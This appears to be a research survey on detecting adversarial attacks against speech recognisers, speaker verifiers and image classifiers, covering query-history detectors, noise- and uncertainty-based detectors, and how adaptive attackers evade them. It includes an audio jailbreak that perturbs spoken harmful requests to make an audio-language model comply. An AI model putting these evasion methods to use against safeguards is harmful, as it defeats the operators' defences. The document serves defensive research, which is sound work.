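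Image researchers more often count queries. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) counts an attack as detected only if the alarm comes before the attack succeeds, and reports the average number of queries before the first alarm. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, its detector caught an attack after 6 queries, or 0.6% of the attack's median length of 957 queries. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) aims to detect an attack in as few queries as possible.

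| Detector | Tested on | Fewest queries before an alarm | Queries at first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Carlini and Wagner | Images | 50 | 52–54, as Li, Shan and colleagues measured it |
| *Blacklight* | Images | 2 | 2–7 on average for most attacks, up to 48 for the slowest |
| *AdvQDet* | Images | 2 | Within 5 for 99% of attacks |
| Guo, Sun and colleagues | Speech recognition | Normally 75 | Given as a noise level, not a count |

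Clock time also limits how the operator can respond. PhantomSound sends about one query a second, based on the times Guo and colleagues report. A detector that waits for 75 queries would first check after about 75 seconds, which is soon enough for an automatic response but probably not for a human reviewer.

### The case for early detection

The argument for watching queries rests on four premises:

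1. The attacker has to send the target many queries.
2. Those queries differ from what ordinary users send.
3. The difference appears before the attack succeeds.
4. The operator can use the alarm to stop the attack.

Some attackers send the target no queries. One reason, according to *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, is that large numbers of similar queries are easy to notice. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that monitoring queries can't detect an attack without queries, so they combine their detector with a classifier trained to resist attacks prepared on other models. This training cut the success of a simple one-step transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

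When the attacker does query, the argument can hold with only a handful of similar queries, at least for images. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated attackers who knew the exact gradient. Blacklight detected all the attacks of one type, which averaged about six queries, and 81% of another, which averaged about three.

Ordinary users also send near-duplicates. For example, a security camera may submit a series of almost identical stills. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found that Blacklight could not distinguish these from an attack. Its false alarm rate averaged 42% on ImageNet, a large image collection. Tuning removed the false alarms, but Blacklight then caught only 54% of attack queries.

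Lee and colleagues' solution is to examine the scores as well. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores drift over time, while the scores for camera stills should only fluctuate. The detector follows the score of one class through a run of similar queries and applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check of whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. The test needs at least 15 queries, and on average the detector identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. It raised no false alarms on sequences of 50 harmless images, including successive camera stills.

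Speech services also receive near-duplicates from legitimate use. An app may resend a file after a network failure, and a customer who fails a voice login will repeat the phrase. The resent file is easy to rule out because its score never changes. The customer is harder to rule out because they may speak more clearly each time and raise the score, as an attacker would. But the waveforms of two spoken attempts differ far more than those of FakeBob's noised copies. A detector that required both close similarity and drifting scores would probably ignore the customer, though Lee and colleagues' evidence for combining the two comes only from images.

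The difference may also appear late. The Boundary Attack on image classifiers, like label-only attacks on speech, starts from an input that already produces the output the attacker wants. Blacklight needed 19 to 48 queries on average to detect this attack, compared with 2 to 7 for the other attacks. That was still early, because the attack needed thousands of queries to make the change small enough, but an attacker who accepts a larger change would finish sooner.

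Finally, an alarm achieves little if the attacker can simply open another account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner close an account at each alarm and assume that the attacker needs something costly to open a new one, such as a valid credit card or phone number. Both unmodified attacks they tested eventually succeeded every time, but after an average of 288 alarms for one and 6,377 for the other. Whether the defence is successful therefore depends on how much a new account costs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, assume that switching accounts costs the attacker almost nothing.

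The best response is to compare queries across all accounts and refuse every query that matches an earlier one. When Blacklight did this, no attack finished within 100,000 queries. Against Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector, which clears its history after each alarm, persistent attackers succeeded 78–100% of the time. Both detectors detected every attack before it succeeded, but Blacklight could stop the attacks because it also flagged most of their later queries. *AdvQDet* suggests returning the stored answer to the earlier, similar query, so that the attacker learns nothing new.

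### When an attack is finished

All these measurements depend on $T$, and $T$ depends on what the attacker wants. In a score-based attack on a verifier, the operator can find $T$ in the log, at the first accepted recording. A label-only attack on a speech recogniser usually has the right transcript from the start and is finished when the command is quiet enough. How quiet it must be depends on where the attacker will play it, so the operator can't determine $T$ from the queries. A sound that would attract attention in a silent room may go unnoticed in a moving car.

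The attack program may also keep running after it has produced working adversarial speech, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does to make the perturbation quieter. FakeBob first searches for the threshold, and that search ends with an accepted recording. If the recording is also quiet enough, the attacker has working adversarial speech before the main attack begins.

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, measured how soon unfinished images start to work. They ran a white-box attack for 30 iterations on three image collections. At each iteration $i$ they computed

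$$\rho_i=\frac{\text{classifier's error rate on the images after iteration } i}{\text{its error rate after iteration } 30}.$$

On undefended classifiers, $\rho_i$ levelled off after about five iterations, so the remaining 25 added little. On two of the collections, each iteration could use up to a tenth of the permitted change, so the attack was near full strength after using at most half of it. On classifiers trained to resist the attack, $\rho_i$ rose steeply for longer, reaching about 0.8 or 0.9 after seven to ten iterations.

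Liu, Khalil and Khreishah wanted to reduce the computation needed for training, and concluded that many intermediate images are already good adversarial examples. A detector's alarm at iteration 10 of 30 could therefore come after the attack had succeeded, even though the program was still running.

The five-iteration figure probably doesn't apply to score-only attacks on speech. The image attacker had the exact gradient and needed only to cause some misclassification, whereas FakeBob has only a rough estimate of the gradient and must push one particular score past a threshold, which took dozens of rounds on average. Each round also uses about 50 queries, so even an attack that levelled off after five rounds would send about 250, enough for most of the detectors above to raise an alarm.

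A researcher testing a speech detector can avoid the problem by checking every intermediate recording against the target and taking the first that works as $T$. For label-only attacks, they would have to repeat this at several loudness levels.

### Attacks without a clear ending

Suppose the target is a bank's voice login. Every trial recording is a real login attempt, so query $T$, which completes the search, also lets the attacker in. Li, Shan and colleagues point out that a defender who doesn't know the attack's settings can't distinguish a trial query from the finished adversarial input. An alarm on query $T$ can still stop the attacker, but only if the detector runs before the bank responds. A detector that reviews the log a minute later would identify the query after the attacker had gained access.

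Suppose the attacker tunes the audio on a public transcription service and then plays it to someone's smart speaker, as in PhantomSound. The service's operator can't observe when the audio first works on the speaker. The recording might fool the speaker while the service still transcribes it correctly, or the reverse. The operator can therefore detect the search but can't confirm that they did so before the audio worked on the speaker. The timing is even harder to determine with Devil's Whisper. Cheng and colleagues explain that it uses a service's confidence scores to build a surrogate model, so the attacker can do part of the search on their own computer.

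An attacker may also give up halfway. If they stop after 400 queries with nothing that works, $T$ is infinite and any alarm counts as early. This can flatter a detector. In Li, Shan and colleagues' tests, fewer than half the runs of some attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries even without a defence, yet the detection rate of 100% includes them. The fairer figure is

$$P(\tau<T \mid T<\infty),$$

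the share of alarms that came in time among attacks that would have succeeded. In Blacklight's case the correction makes no difference, because it detected every attack, but it could matter for a weaker detector.

An alarm on an abandoned attack is still correct, because the attacker did send the queries. The attacker may also return. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that attacks can be intermittent and last a long time, which makes it hard to decide when to delete a query history. A post-hoc detector might find nothing after an abandoned attack, since no finished recording exists.

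### Judging a file and judging conduct

Each kind of detector can catch attacks that the other misses. A post-hoc detector can examine audio that the attacker prepared on their own computer or on another company's service. But it may do badly on early trial recordings, which contain little or no effective perturbation. Wang and colleagues argue that most single-input detectors were developed for white-box attacks and don't suit intermediate queries. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) studies a single-image detector that works better as the attack nears its final solution. A history of queries provides evidence earlier, when each input may look harmless on its own.

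Detection during generation and detection of finished audio can also support each other. Rajaratnam and colleagues' detector missed 8.8% of adversarial recordings. An attacker who could keep submitting finished recordings, each with an independent 8.8% chance of getting through, would need about 11 attempts on average. A post-hoc detector would treat these as separate files, but an operator who kept a history would notice that one account had sent ten rejected recordings in a row.

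Detecting an attack during generation means judging a user's conduct, which requires information that the audio doesn't contain. Suppose a bank hires a security tester to run FakeBob against its own verifier. The tester's queries are the same as a criminal's, so a good detector should raise an alarm on both. The detector would correctly report that someone is searching for adversarial audio, but the bank would be wrong to close the account. Only the tester has permission, and the bank has to record that separately, for example by registering the test account in advance. A post-hoc detector avoids this difficulty because it classifies only the file, and the tester's finished recording is adversarial whoever made it.

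## What one unfinished recording can reveal

A single trial recording can reveal an attack in two ways. The perturbation may leave traces in the sound, such as a faint hiss in the pauses between words. The speech system may also respond oddly, because the perturbation is pushing it towards an answer that the recording would not otherwise get. These traces in the sound should be present as soon as the attacker changes anything, even if the attack never works. An odd response should become clear only as the attack nears success, so it is less useful for early detection.

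No published test has run the speech detectors described here on recordings taken from the middle of an attack. The closest substitute is a recording from a failed attack, where the audio was altered but never produced the answer the attacker wanted. Several experiments included failed attacks, and detectors that look for noise performed very differently on them from detectors that look for odd responses.

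Many of the results are AUROCs, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Listening to the pauses

Chen (2022), in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, designed a detector for FakeBob, the score-based attack on speaker verification. Its name is MEH-FEST, for "minimum energy in high frequencies for short time", and it works as follows:

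1. Cut the recording into short overlapping frames. Each frame lasts 25 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds.
2. Compute how strong each frequency is in each frame. This step is the short-time Fourier transform.
3. In each frame, add up the energy above 7 kHz. The recordings have 16,000 samples per second, so the highest frequency they can contain is 8 kHz.
4. Take the lowest of these sums, and flag the recording if it exceeds a threshold.

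In symbols, the detector computes

$$E=\min_m\sum_{k\,\ge\,7\text{ kHz}}|X[k,m]|^2 ,$$

where $X[k,m]$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in frame $m$.

Chen's example shows why the quietest frame matters. While the person is speaking, the waveform swings between −0.27 and 0.22, but during a pause it stays within 0.0008 of zero. FakeBob may change any sample by up to 0.002, which is less than a hundredth of the loudest speech but larger than any original sample in the pause. The contrast is stronger at high frequencies, because ordinary speech has little energy there, while FakeBob's perturbation spreads evenly over all frequencies, like white noise. The high-frequency minimum across frames rose from $7.7\times10^{-6}$ in the original recording to $1.9\times10^{-3}$ in the adversarial version, about 250 times as much.

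The perturbation probably resembles white noise because FakeBob builds it from gradient estimates that are weighted sums of random noise.

Chen set the threshold at $1.52\times10^{-4}$, the average $E$ of 480 unaltered recordings plus three standard deviations. None of 120 other unaltered recordings exceeded it, but the highest came close, at $1.51\times10^{-4}$. At this threshold, MEH-FEST missed one of 1,872 FakeBob recordings made against GMM verifiers and none of those made against i-vector verifiers. Each check took 3.4 milliseconds.

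The 1,872 recordings included failed attacks, and Chen's success rates imply that there were roughly 340. The one recording that MEH-FEST missed was a failed attack. MEH-FEST therefore detects the perturbation whether or not the verifier accepts the recording, as a detector of unfinished attacks must. But the failed attacks had run for all 1,000 rounds allowed, so their perturbations had plenty of time to grow.

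How early the alarm would come is a matter of inference. Chen shows that for white noise with standard deviation $s$, in a recording of about five seconds,

$$E\approx 2057\,s^2 ,$$

so the threshold corresponds to $s=0.00027$. FakeBob moves every sample up or down by a fixed step in each round. With a step of 0.0003, the perturbation would cross the threshold after a single round. With a much smaller step of 0.00005, it would need about 6 rounds if every sample kept moving in the same direction, and about 30 if the directions were random. Since FakeBob's attacks took 39 to 84 rounds on average, MEH-FEST would probably raise an alarm before a typical attack succeeded. The noise that FakeBob adds to its trial copies should bring the alarm forward further.

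### Hiding from a noise detector

An attacker who knows about MEH-FEST can make the perturbation quieter to evade it. When Chen lowered the cap on the perturbation from 0.002 to 0.00025, the detector missed 93% of the recordings. But the attack then succeeded only 42% of the time, down from 90%, and the whole set of attacks took 144 hours instead of 31. Adding a little white noise to each of these recordings before the verifier scored it cut the success rate to 7%, while the verifier's own error rate rose only from 6.2% to 6.6%. The longer running time presumably means more queries, which would make this attacker easier to detect from a history of queries.

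The attacker can also leave the quietest frame untouched. The minimum then stays as it was in the original recording, so MEH-FEST does not detect the attack. Chen proposes using the second-lowest frame instead, or the third-lowest if the attacker preserves that one too, and so on. This worked well when the attacker preserved up to ten frames. At 20 frames the detector missed 60% of the attacks, and at 30 it missed all of them. Thirty frames are less than a second of audio, and the attack still succeeded 85% of the time with them untouched.

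Part of this failure came from the automatic rule for setting the threshold. With thresholds that Chen chose by hand, the detector missed only 0.4% of attacks that protected 20 frames, with a false alarm rate of 5.8%. When attacks protected 50 frames, both error rates were about a third. These figures assume that the defender knows how many frames the attacker is protecting.

This evasion may work less well during generation than on finished audio. In Chen's version, the attacker restores the protected frames after each update to the working recording. But the noised copies that FakeBob sends to estimate the gradient could still have noise in those frames, unless the attacker keeps them clean as well. That is easy to do, but an attacker who overlooks it might send thousands of detectable queries before producing a recording that evades detection. Nobody appears to have tested this.

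Other research supports Chen's focus on pauses and high frequencies. In *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, Nielsen and Tan (2022) trained neural networks to recognise finished recordings from Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. With features that represent high frequencies in more detail, the networks achieved an AUROC above 0.99 on the parts without speech and about 0.94 on the parts with speech.

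They also found that background noise can ruin detection. When the babble of other voices was 20 decibels quieter than the speech, their best feature overall had an AUROC of 0.96. This fell to 0.69 when the babble was as loud as the speech, and to 0.50, no better than chance, with equally loud kitchen noise. An operator whose customers call from kitchens and busy streets would have to tolerate noisy pauses, and an attacker could exploit that by starting from a noisy recording.

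Some perturbations also don't behave like added noise. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Parveez tested MEH-FEST on two speech recognisers. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the AUROC was 1.00 on Wav2Vec2 and 0.88 on Whisper. Against AdvReverb, which disguises its changes as reverberation, it was 0.48 and 0.53, probably because the echo of a silent stretch is also silent. A measure of low-frequency energy reached 0.96 on AdvReverb but only about 0.5 on the other attacks, so an operator would need several noise measures to cover different kinds of perturbation.

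### A probe that detected failed attacks too

An experiment on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech as input, suggests that a detector examining a model's internal state is no more likely to find signs of an attack's success than traces of noise. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied AdvWave-P, an attack that perturbs a spoken harmful request to make the model comply. With full access to the model, the attack succeeded on 77% of 520 requests.

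The detection test used 50 requests and a probe, a simple linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations near its last layer. The probe perfectly separated adversarial audio from both clean speech and speech harmlessly corrupted with ordinary noise or with MP3 or Opus compression.

The researchers trained the probe only on attacks with a perturbation cap of 0.01, but its AUROC was still 1.00 on attacks with caps of 0.005 and 0.02. Those attacks succeeded 84% and 76% of the time while the attack program was running, but only 32% and 40% of the time when the researchers ran the saved audio through the model again. The probe detected the failed attacks too, so it was responding to this type of perturbation and not to the model's compliance.

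Looking inside the model was also unnecessary, because a classifier trained on the sound's frequency content did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.999 against harmlessly corrupted speech. Simpler measures that needed no training on attacks did much worse on that comparison. The AUROC for the share of energy in the high frequencies fell from 0.92 against clean speech to 0.64 against corrupted speech, and the AUROC for spectral flatness, which measures how noise-like a sound is, fell from 1.00 to 0.57. A detector can therefore score well when tested only against clean harmless recordings, yet mistake a compressed phone call for an attack. MEH-FEST uses a related measure, although Chen's harmless recordings included some with audible background noise.

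A detector that doesn't depend on whether an attack has succeeded is well suited to catching attacks early, and a perturbation at half the usual cap is a reasonable stand-in for one that is still growing. But Chen, Kim and colleagues did not test audio from partway through an attack. AdvWave-P also uses the model's gradients to adjust its audio, so its early versions may differ from those of an attacker who has only the model's scores.

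### Distorting the audio and watching the score

*FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looks for an odd response from the speech system. It assumes that adversarial audio works only because its perturbation is precisely tuned. Distorting the audio should spoil that tuning and change the system's answer, whereas the system should still recognize the speaker in an ordinary recording of the right person.

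They compared 15 ways of distorting audio and kept six: adding noise, adding reverberation, compressing the file, rounding the sample values, deleting short chunks and deleting narrow frequency bands. FraudWhistler uses two strengths of noise and two of rounding, which makes eight altered versions of each recording. The speaker recognition system scores all eight, and FraudWhistler subtracts the score of the original:

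$$\Delta_i=S(x^{(i)})-S(x).$$

It then combines these differences with summary figures, such as their average and variance, and passes them to a classifier trained only on harmless recordings. The classifier needs exact scores, which the operator has. When Wang, Xu and colleagues gave it only the system's decisions, it accepted just 31% of harmless recordings in speaker verification.

FraudWhistler was tested on speaker recognition systems built on ECAPA-TDNN, against five attacks that had full access to the model. In speaker verification, it cut the proportion of attacks that fooled the system from 83% to 2.4%. It also wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless recordings.

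FraudWhistler was much worse at detecting failed attacks than successful ones. The published percentages imply that 417 of the 500 attacks on the unprotected verifier succeeded, and that FraudWhistler missed 12 (3%) of those and 49 (59%) of the 83 that failed. Across this task and the two speaker identification tasks in the same experiment, it missed 20 of 1,214 successful attacks and 140 of 286 failed ones. Missing failed attacks hardly matters for keeping impostors out, since the system rejects those attacks anyway, but it matters a great deal for detection during generation because nearly all of an attacker's queries are failures.

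The problem would probably be worst at the start of a run. If an attack raises the score from 0.20 to 0.60 in 200 equal steps, the score after 10 steps is 0.22. A distortion that completely destroyed the perturbation at that point would lower the score by only 0.02, apart from its effect on the speech itself. At the end of the attack, it would lower the score by 0.40. FraudWhistler has no published test on such intermediate audio, but this reasoning and the failed attacks both suggest that its alarm would come late.

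Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the whole design and tunes the perturbation to survive all six distortions. This attacker succeeded about 75% of the time with a large enough perturbation, but the noise was then easy to hear. In a listening test with 31 volunteers, people became better at spotting the attacks as the noise grew, while FraudWhistler became worse. The two were equally accurate at 84%, which the researchers give as the worst case. That worst case applies only if somebody is listening. A bank's automated login has no listener, so an attacker there could use a louder perturbation, which FraudWhistler would detect less accurately.

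### Measuring the recogniser's uncertainty

A speech recogniser computes a probability for every possible letter or word fragment at each moment of the recording. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023), in *DistriBlock*, expected adversarial audio to make these probabilities less decisive. One of their measures is entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th option. If the recogniser gives one letter 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06. If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 0.69.

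DistriBlock also records the highest, lowest and median probability at each moment, and how much the probabilities change from one moment to the next, then summarises each measure over the whole recording. The simplest version estimates the normal range of one summary from harmless speech and flags recordings that fall outside it. The median probability, averaged over the recording, worked slightly better than entropy.

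Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher tested it on seven recognisers covering English, German, Italian and Mandarin, with 100 harmless and 100 adversarial recordings for each attack. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the average AUROC was 0.99 when the harmless recordings were clean and 0.97 when they contained background noise. The averages were the same against a version of the attack that hides its noise from human hearing.

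The detector did far worse against a genetic attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. The average AUROC was 0.60, or 0.69 for a version of DistriBlock that used a small neural network. This attack changed between 18% and 44% of the words, while the strongest untargeted attack in the study changed nearly all of them. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher suggest that the genetic attack is hard to detect because it changes the transcript so little. If so, DistriBlock would also struggle with the first queries of an attack, which hardly change the output.

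An attack could be easier to detect midway than when it is finished. To replace one phrase with another, a score-based attack has to move probability from the original letters to the new ones, and at some point the recogniser must give substantial probability to both. Its uncertainty could then be higher than it is for the finished recording. In a label-only attack that starts from a clearly audible command, uncertainty would instead start low and grow as the attacker hides the command. All of this is inference, since Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher report results only for the output of completed attacks.

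An attacker who knows about DistriBlock can defeat it by making the probabilities look normal. Such attacks reduced the simple detector's accuracy to about 45%, slightly worse than guessing, but they required louder perturbations. Ordinary perturbations were 31 to 54 decibels quieter than the speech on average, depending on the recogniser, while the adaptive ones averaged at most 18 decibels quieter. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher then filtered each recording and checked whether its transcript changed. This caught most of the adaptive attacks, with an average accuracy of 88% to 97%, depending on the version of DistriBlock. However, they had designed those attacks to evade DistriBlock, not the filter.

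### Running the same model at different precisions

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) looks for instability without distorting the audio. It runs the same recogniser in three number formats. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, while FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits and round more coarsely. The rounding slightly alters every calculation in the model. Ordinary speech almost always gives the same transcript in all three formats, but adversarial audio tuned in one format often gives a different transcript in another.

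The detector compares each pair of transcripts, counts the proportion of words that differ, and averages the three results. For example, if two formats produce the same four-word transcript and the third differs by one word, the comparisons give 0%, 25% and 25%, and the score is about 17%. For harmless speech, the average score was below 1% on each of the three models with a reported average.

How well varying the precision worked depended on the type of recogniser. On English speech, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 for two of the older designs, but only 0.75 to 0.78 for a transformer model and 0.77 to 0.86 for Whisper. DistriBlock scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the same recordings, but varying the precision requires only transcripts, not probabilities. It also took 0.08 seconds per recording, compared with 7.36 seconds for an older method that keeps adding noise until the transcript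 changes.

An adaptive attacker can tune the audio in all three formats at once. This worked every time, reduced the AUROC to 0.48 or less, and made the perturbation only 1 to 2.4 decibels louder relative to the speech. Combining the method with DistriBlock's entropy measure forced the attacker to use a much louder perturbation. Against the toughest combination, it was about as loud as the speech in one case and no more than 4 decibels quieter in the others. The combined detector still failed to detect the attack, with an AUROC of about 0.5, so this defence also depends on a listener or a separate noise detector.

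Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues tested only finished adversarial recordings, with no failed attacks to stand in for unfinished ones. The method might still work on some intermediate audio. A label-only attacker deliberately sends recordings close to the point where the transcript changes, because the answers there are informative. Rounding errors are also most likely to change the transcript near that point. Early queries in a score-based attack on an ordinary recording are far from any such point, so the three formats would probably all give the same transcript.

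### Failed attacks as a stand-in for unfinished ones

| Detector | System tested | Closest test to intermediate audio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEH-FEST (Chen) | Speaker verification | Failed FakeBob attacks | Missed 1 of about 340 |
| Internal probe (Chen, Kim and colleagues) | Audio-language model | Attacks at new perturbation caps, most of which failed when rerun | AUROC 1.00 |
| FraudWhistler (Wang, Xu and colleagues) | Speaker recognition | Failed white-box attacks | Missed 140 of 286 |
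| DistriBlock (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher) | Speech recognition | A genetic attack that changed few words | AUROC 0.60–0.69 |
| Precision-Varying Prediction (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues) | Speech recognition | None | Unknown |

The two detectors that respond to noise did very well on attacks that hadn't succeeded, and the two that respond to the system's behaviour did poorly. The comparison is rough because the attacks and target systems differ. MEH-FEST also had the advantage of being tested on the attack it was designed to detect. But it is the only one of the five whose main test used an attack that learns from the target's scores, which makes it the most relevant to an operator monitoring queries as they arrive.

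A researcher could run a better test simply by saving every query from a FakeBob attack, passing each one to the detector, and noting whether the first alarm came before the first accepted recording.

A weak detector may miss an attack even over thousands of queries, because its verdicts on similar recordings are probably not independent. FraudWhistler missed 49% of failed attacks. If its verdicts on queries were independent, it would miss ten in a row less than 0.1% of the time. But the 50 copies in a round of FakeBob are the same recording with slightly different noise, so a detector that misses one will probably miss most of the others. Its verdict is more likely to change when the working recording does, so 4,200 queries in 84 rounds may give it closer to 84 chances to catch the attack than 4,200.

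## Recognising a run of similar queries

Near-identical queries give a detector little extra evidence if it judges each one separately, but their similarity is a sign of an attack. Stateful detection checks for this similarity by comparing each new query with earlier ones.

Every measurement in this section comes from image classifiers, not speech systems. The speech detector of Guo, Sun and colleagues compares audio fingerprints instead.

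### Mean distance to the nearest stored queries

The detector that Chen, Carlini and Wagner built in 2019 uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a code of 256 numbers. It stores every code in a history for that user. When a new image $x$ arrives, it finds the $k$ stored codes nearest to the new one and averages the distances:

$$D_k(x)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big\lVert E(x)-E(x_{(j)})\big\rVert_2 .$$

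Here $E$ is the encoder, $x_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th nearest stored query, and the double bars stand for Euclidean distance. The detector raises an alarm if $D_k(x)$ is below a threshold $\delta$.

Comparing the images pixel by pixel would be simpler, but it is a poor way to tell whether two images are versions of the same picture. An image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 colour values. Brightening each by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image a distance of $0.05\sqrt{3072}\approx 2.8$, although it shows exactly the same thing. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore trained the encoder on pairs of images. Some pairs were an image and a rotated, shifted or brightened version of it, with codes $e_i$ and $e_p$. Others were two unrelated images, with codes $e_j$ and $e_n$. Training minimised

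$$\lVert e_i-e_p\rVert^2+\max\big(0,\;m^2-\lVert e_j-e_n\rVert^2\big).$$

The first term pulls the codes for versions of the same picture together, and the second pushes the codes for unrelated pictures apart until the distance between them is at least $m = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$.

The encoder helped mainly when the attacker altered the queries heavily. Against an attack that strongly changed the brightness of each query, the detector raised an average of 481 alarms per successful attack with the encoder and 60 with pixel distance. With milder changes, the two did equally well.

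To set the threshold $\delta$, they treated the CIFAR-10 training images as queries from one user in random order, and chose the value at which 0.1% of them (50 of 50,000) would raise an alarm. This harmless traffic is easy to tell from an attack because few of the images are near-duplicates.

A larger $k$ allows a higher threshold at the same false alarm rate, so the attacker has to spread the queries further apart. But the detector can't flag anything until it has stored $k$ codes. The permitted threshold rose steeply up to about $k=50$ and then levelled off, so $k$ was set to 50.

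In tests of the detector, two label-only attacks, a version of NES and the Boundary Attack, needed 325,200 and 14,720 queries on average. Both set off about one alarm per 51 queries. The detector cannot raise alarms more often than that, because it clears the user's history after each one and has to store another 50 codes before it can judge the next query. It therefore flagged less than 2% of the attacks' queries, even though it recognised the attacks almost perfectly.

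Attackers who see scores are harder to detect. In an appendix, Chen, Carlini and Wagner describe how such an attacker can evade the detector, and report that the method worked.

### Five stored codes and two new queries

Suppose that each code has two numbers instead of 256, that $k$ is 3, and that the threshold is 1.5. A user's history contains five codes. Two, (0, 0) and (1, 7), come from unrelated photographs. The other three, (4, 3), (4.1, 3) and (4, 3.1), come from slightly altered copies of one image. Two new queries then arrive. One is a harmless resend of the first photograph, saved in a different format, with the code (0.1, 0). The other is the next altered copy in an attack, with the code (4.1, 3.1).

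| Stored code | Distance from the resent photograph | Distance from the attack query |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.10 | 5.14 |
| (1, 7) | 7.06 | 4.98 |
| (4, 3) | 4.92 | 0.14 |
| (4.1, 3) | 5.00 | 0.10 |
| (4, 3.1) | 4.98 | 0.10 |
| Mean of the three nearest | 3.33 | 0.11 |

The attack query's mean of 0.11 is below the threshold, so it raises an alarm. The photograph's mean of 3.33 is well above it.

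The nearest stored code is 0.10 away in both cases, so a detector that used only the closest match would treat the two queries alike. Averaging over three protects a user who sends something twice from being flagged, though not one who sends it four times. It also means the detector has to wait for three similar copies before it can flag an attack. If it clears the history after flagging, the next three copies pass unchecked.

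### Hashes instead of a learned code

Blacklight, the detector of Li, Shan and colleagues, needs no trained encoder. It makes a fingerprint of each image in four steps:

1. Round every colour value coarsely, in steps of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255.
2. Lay the values out in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 of these overlapping windows.
3. Turn each window into a number with a one-way hash function, which gives a completely different result if anything in the window changes. The function also uses a secret random value, so an attacker can't predict the results.
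4. Sort the numbers and keep the top 50.

Blacklight flags an image if more than 25 of its 50 numbers also appear in a single stored fingerprint. Because it sorts the numbers the same way every time, two images that share most of their windows also share most of their 50 numbers. If 90% of the windows match, about 45 of the 50 numbers match too.

A rough calculation shows how similar two images must be for Blacklight to flag a query. If they differ by 1, on a scale of 0 to 255, in every colour value, and the values are independent and evenly spread, each value has a 1 in 50 chance of rounding differently. A window of 20 values therefore stays the same with probability $0.98^{20}\approx0.67$, so about 33 of the 50 numbers match and Blacklight flags the image. If the difference is 3, the probability falls to $0.94^{20}\approx0.29$, only about 14 numbers match, and Blacklight misses the image.

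The attacks in Li, Shan and colleagues' tests could generally change an image by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 on a scale from 0 to 255. A late trial version may therefore no longer match the original image, but it still matches the versions sent just before it, so the detector has to remember the whole run and not only the first query.

Looking up 50 numbers in a table is fast, and the time hardly grows with the size of the history. Blacklight can check a query against 100,000 earlier ones in a few milliseconds, and a million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes. The search time of Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector grows in proportion to the size of its history. Its faster search lets Blacklight keep one history for all users and clear it on a schedule, such as once a day, instead of after each alarm.

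On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged 69% of the queries in the Boundary Attack and at least 96% of those in the other four attacks tested. Its false alarm rate on ordinary test images was below 0.1%. But one match is enough to trigger it, so it would probably have flagged the resent photograph in the example above. Li, Shan and colleagues limit the harm by rejecting only the matching query and leaving the account open.

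### Tuning an encoder against attacks

In AdvQDet, Wang and colleagues went back to a learned code. They started with the image encoder of CLIP, a large model that other researchers had trained on pictures and their captions, and tuned 20 small extra inputs that steer what the encoder pays attention to. For a pair of images $i$ and $j$ made from the same original, the training loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(e_i,e_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(e_i,e_n)/\tau\big)},$$

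where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two codes, the sum covers the images in the training batch, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss falls as $e_i$ becomes more similar to $e_j$ than to the codes of other pictures. Half the loss came from pairs with ordinary alterations, such as cropping. The other half came from the same pairs after a white-box attack had perturbed both images, so the encoder learned to recognise a picture even in adversarial form.

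AdvQDet compares each new query with the stored queries of all users and flags the new query if its similarity to any of them is above 0.95, or 0.9 for larger images. It raised its first alarm after 2.66 queries on average across seven attacks and five image collections, compared with 27.12 for Blacklight.

The number of queries Blacklight needed varied widely between attacks, which its average does not show. It detected three of the seven attacks by about the third query and another three within 7 to 11 queries. It needed 238 to 297 queries to detect the seventh, the Boundary Attack, on the three collections with larger images. Li, Shan and colleagues had measured 48 queries for this attack on ImageNet, so the result evidently depends heavily on the attack's setup.

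HopSkipJump, one of the attacks that Blacklight took 7 to 9 queries to detect, begins with a binary search between two different pictures. Its first queries are therefore far apart, and the gap halves each time. By the rough calculation above, Blacklight starts to find matches at a difference of about 1, so the seven halvings needed to get there from 128 probably explain the delay.

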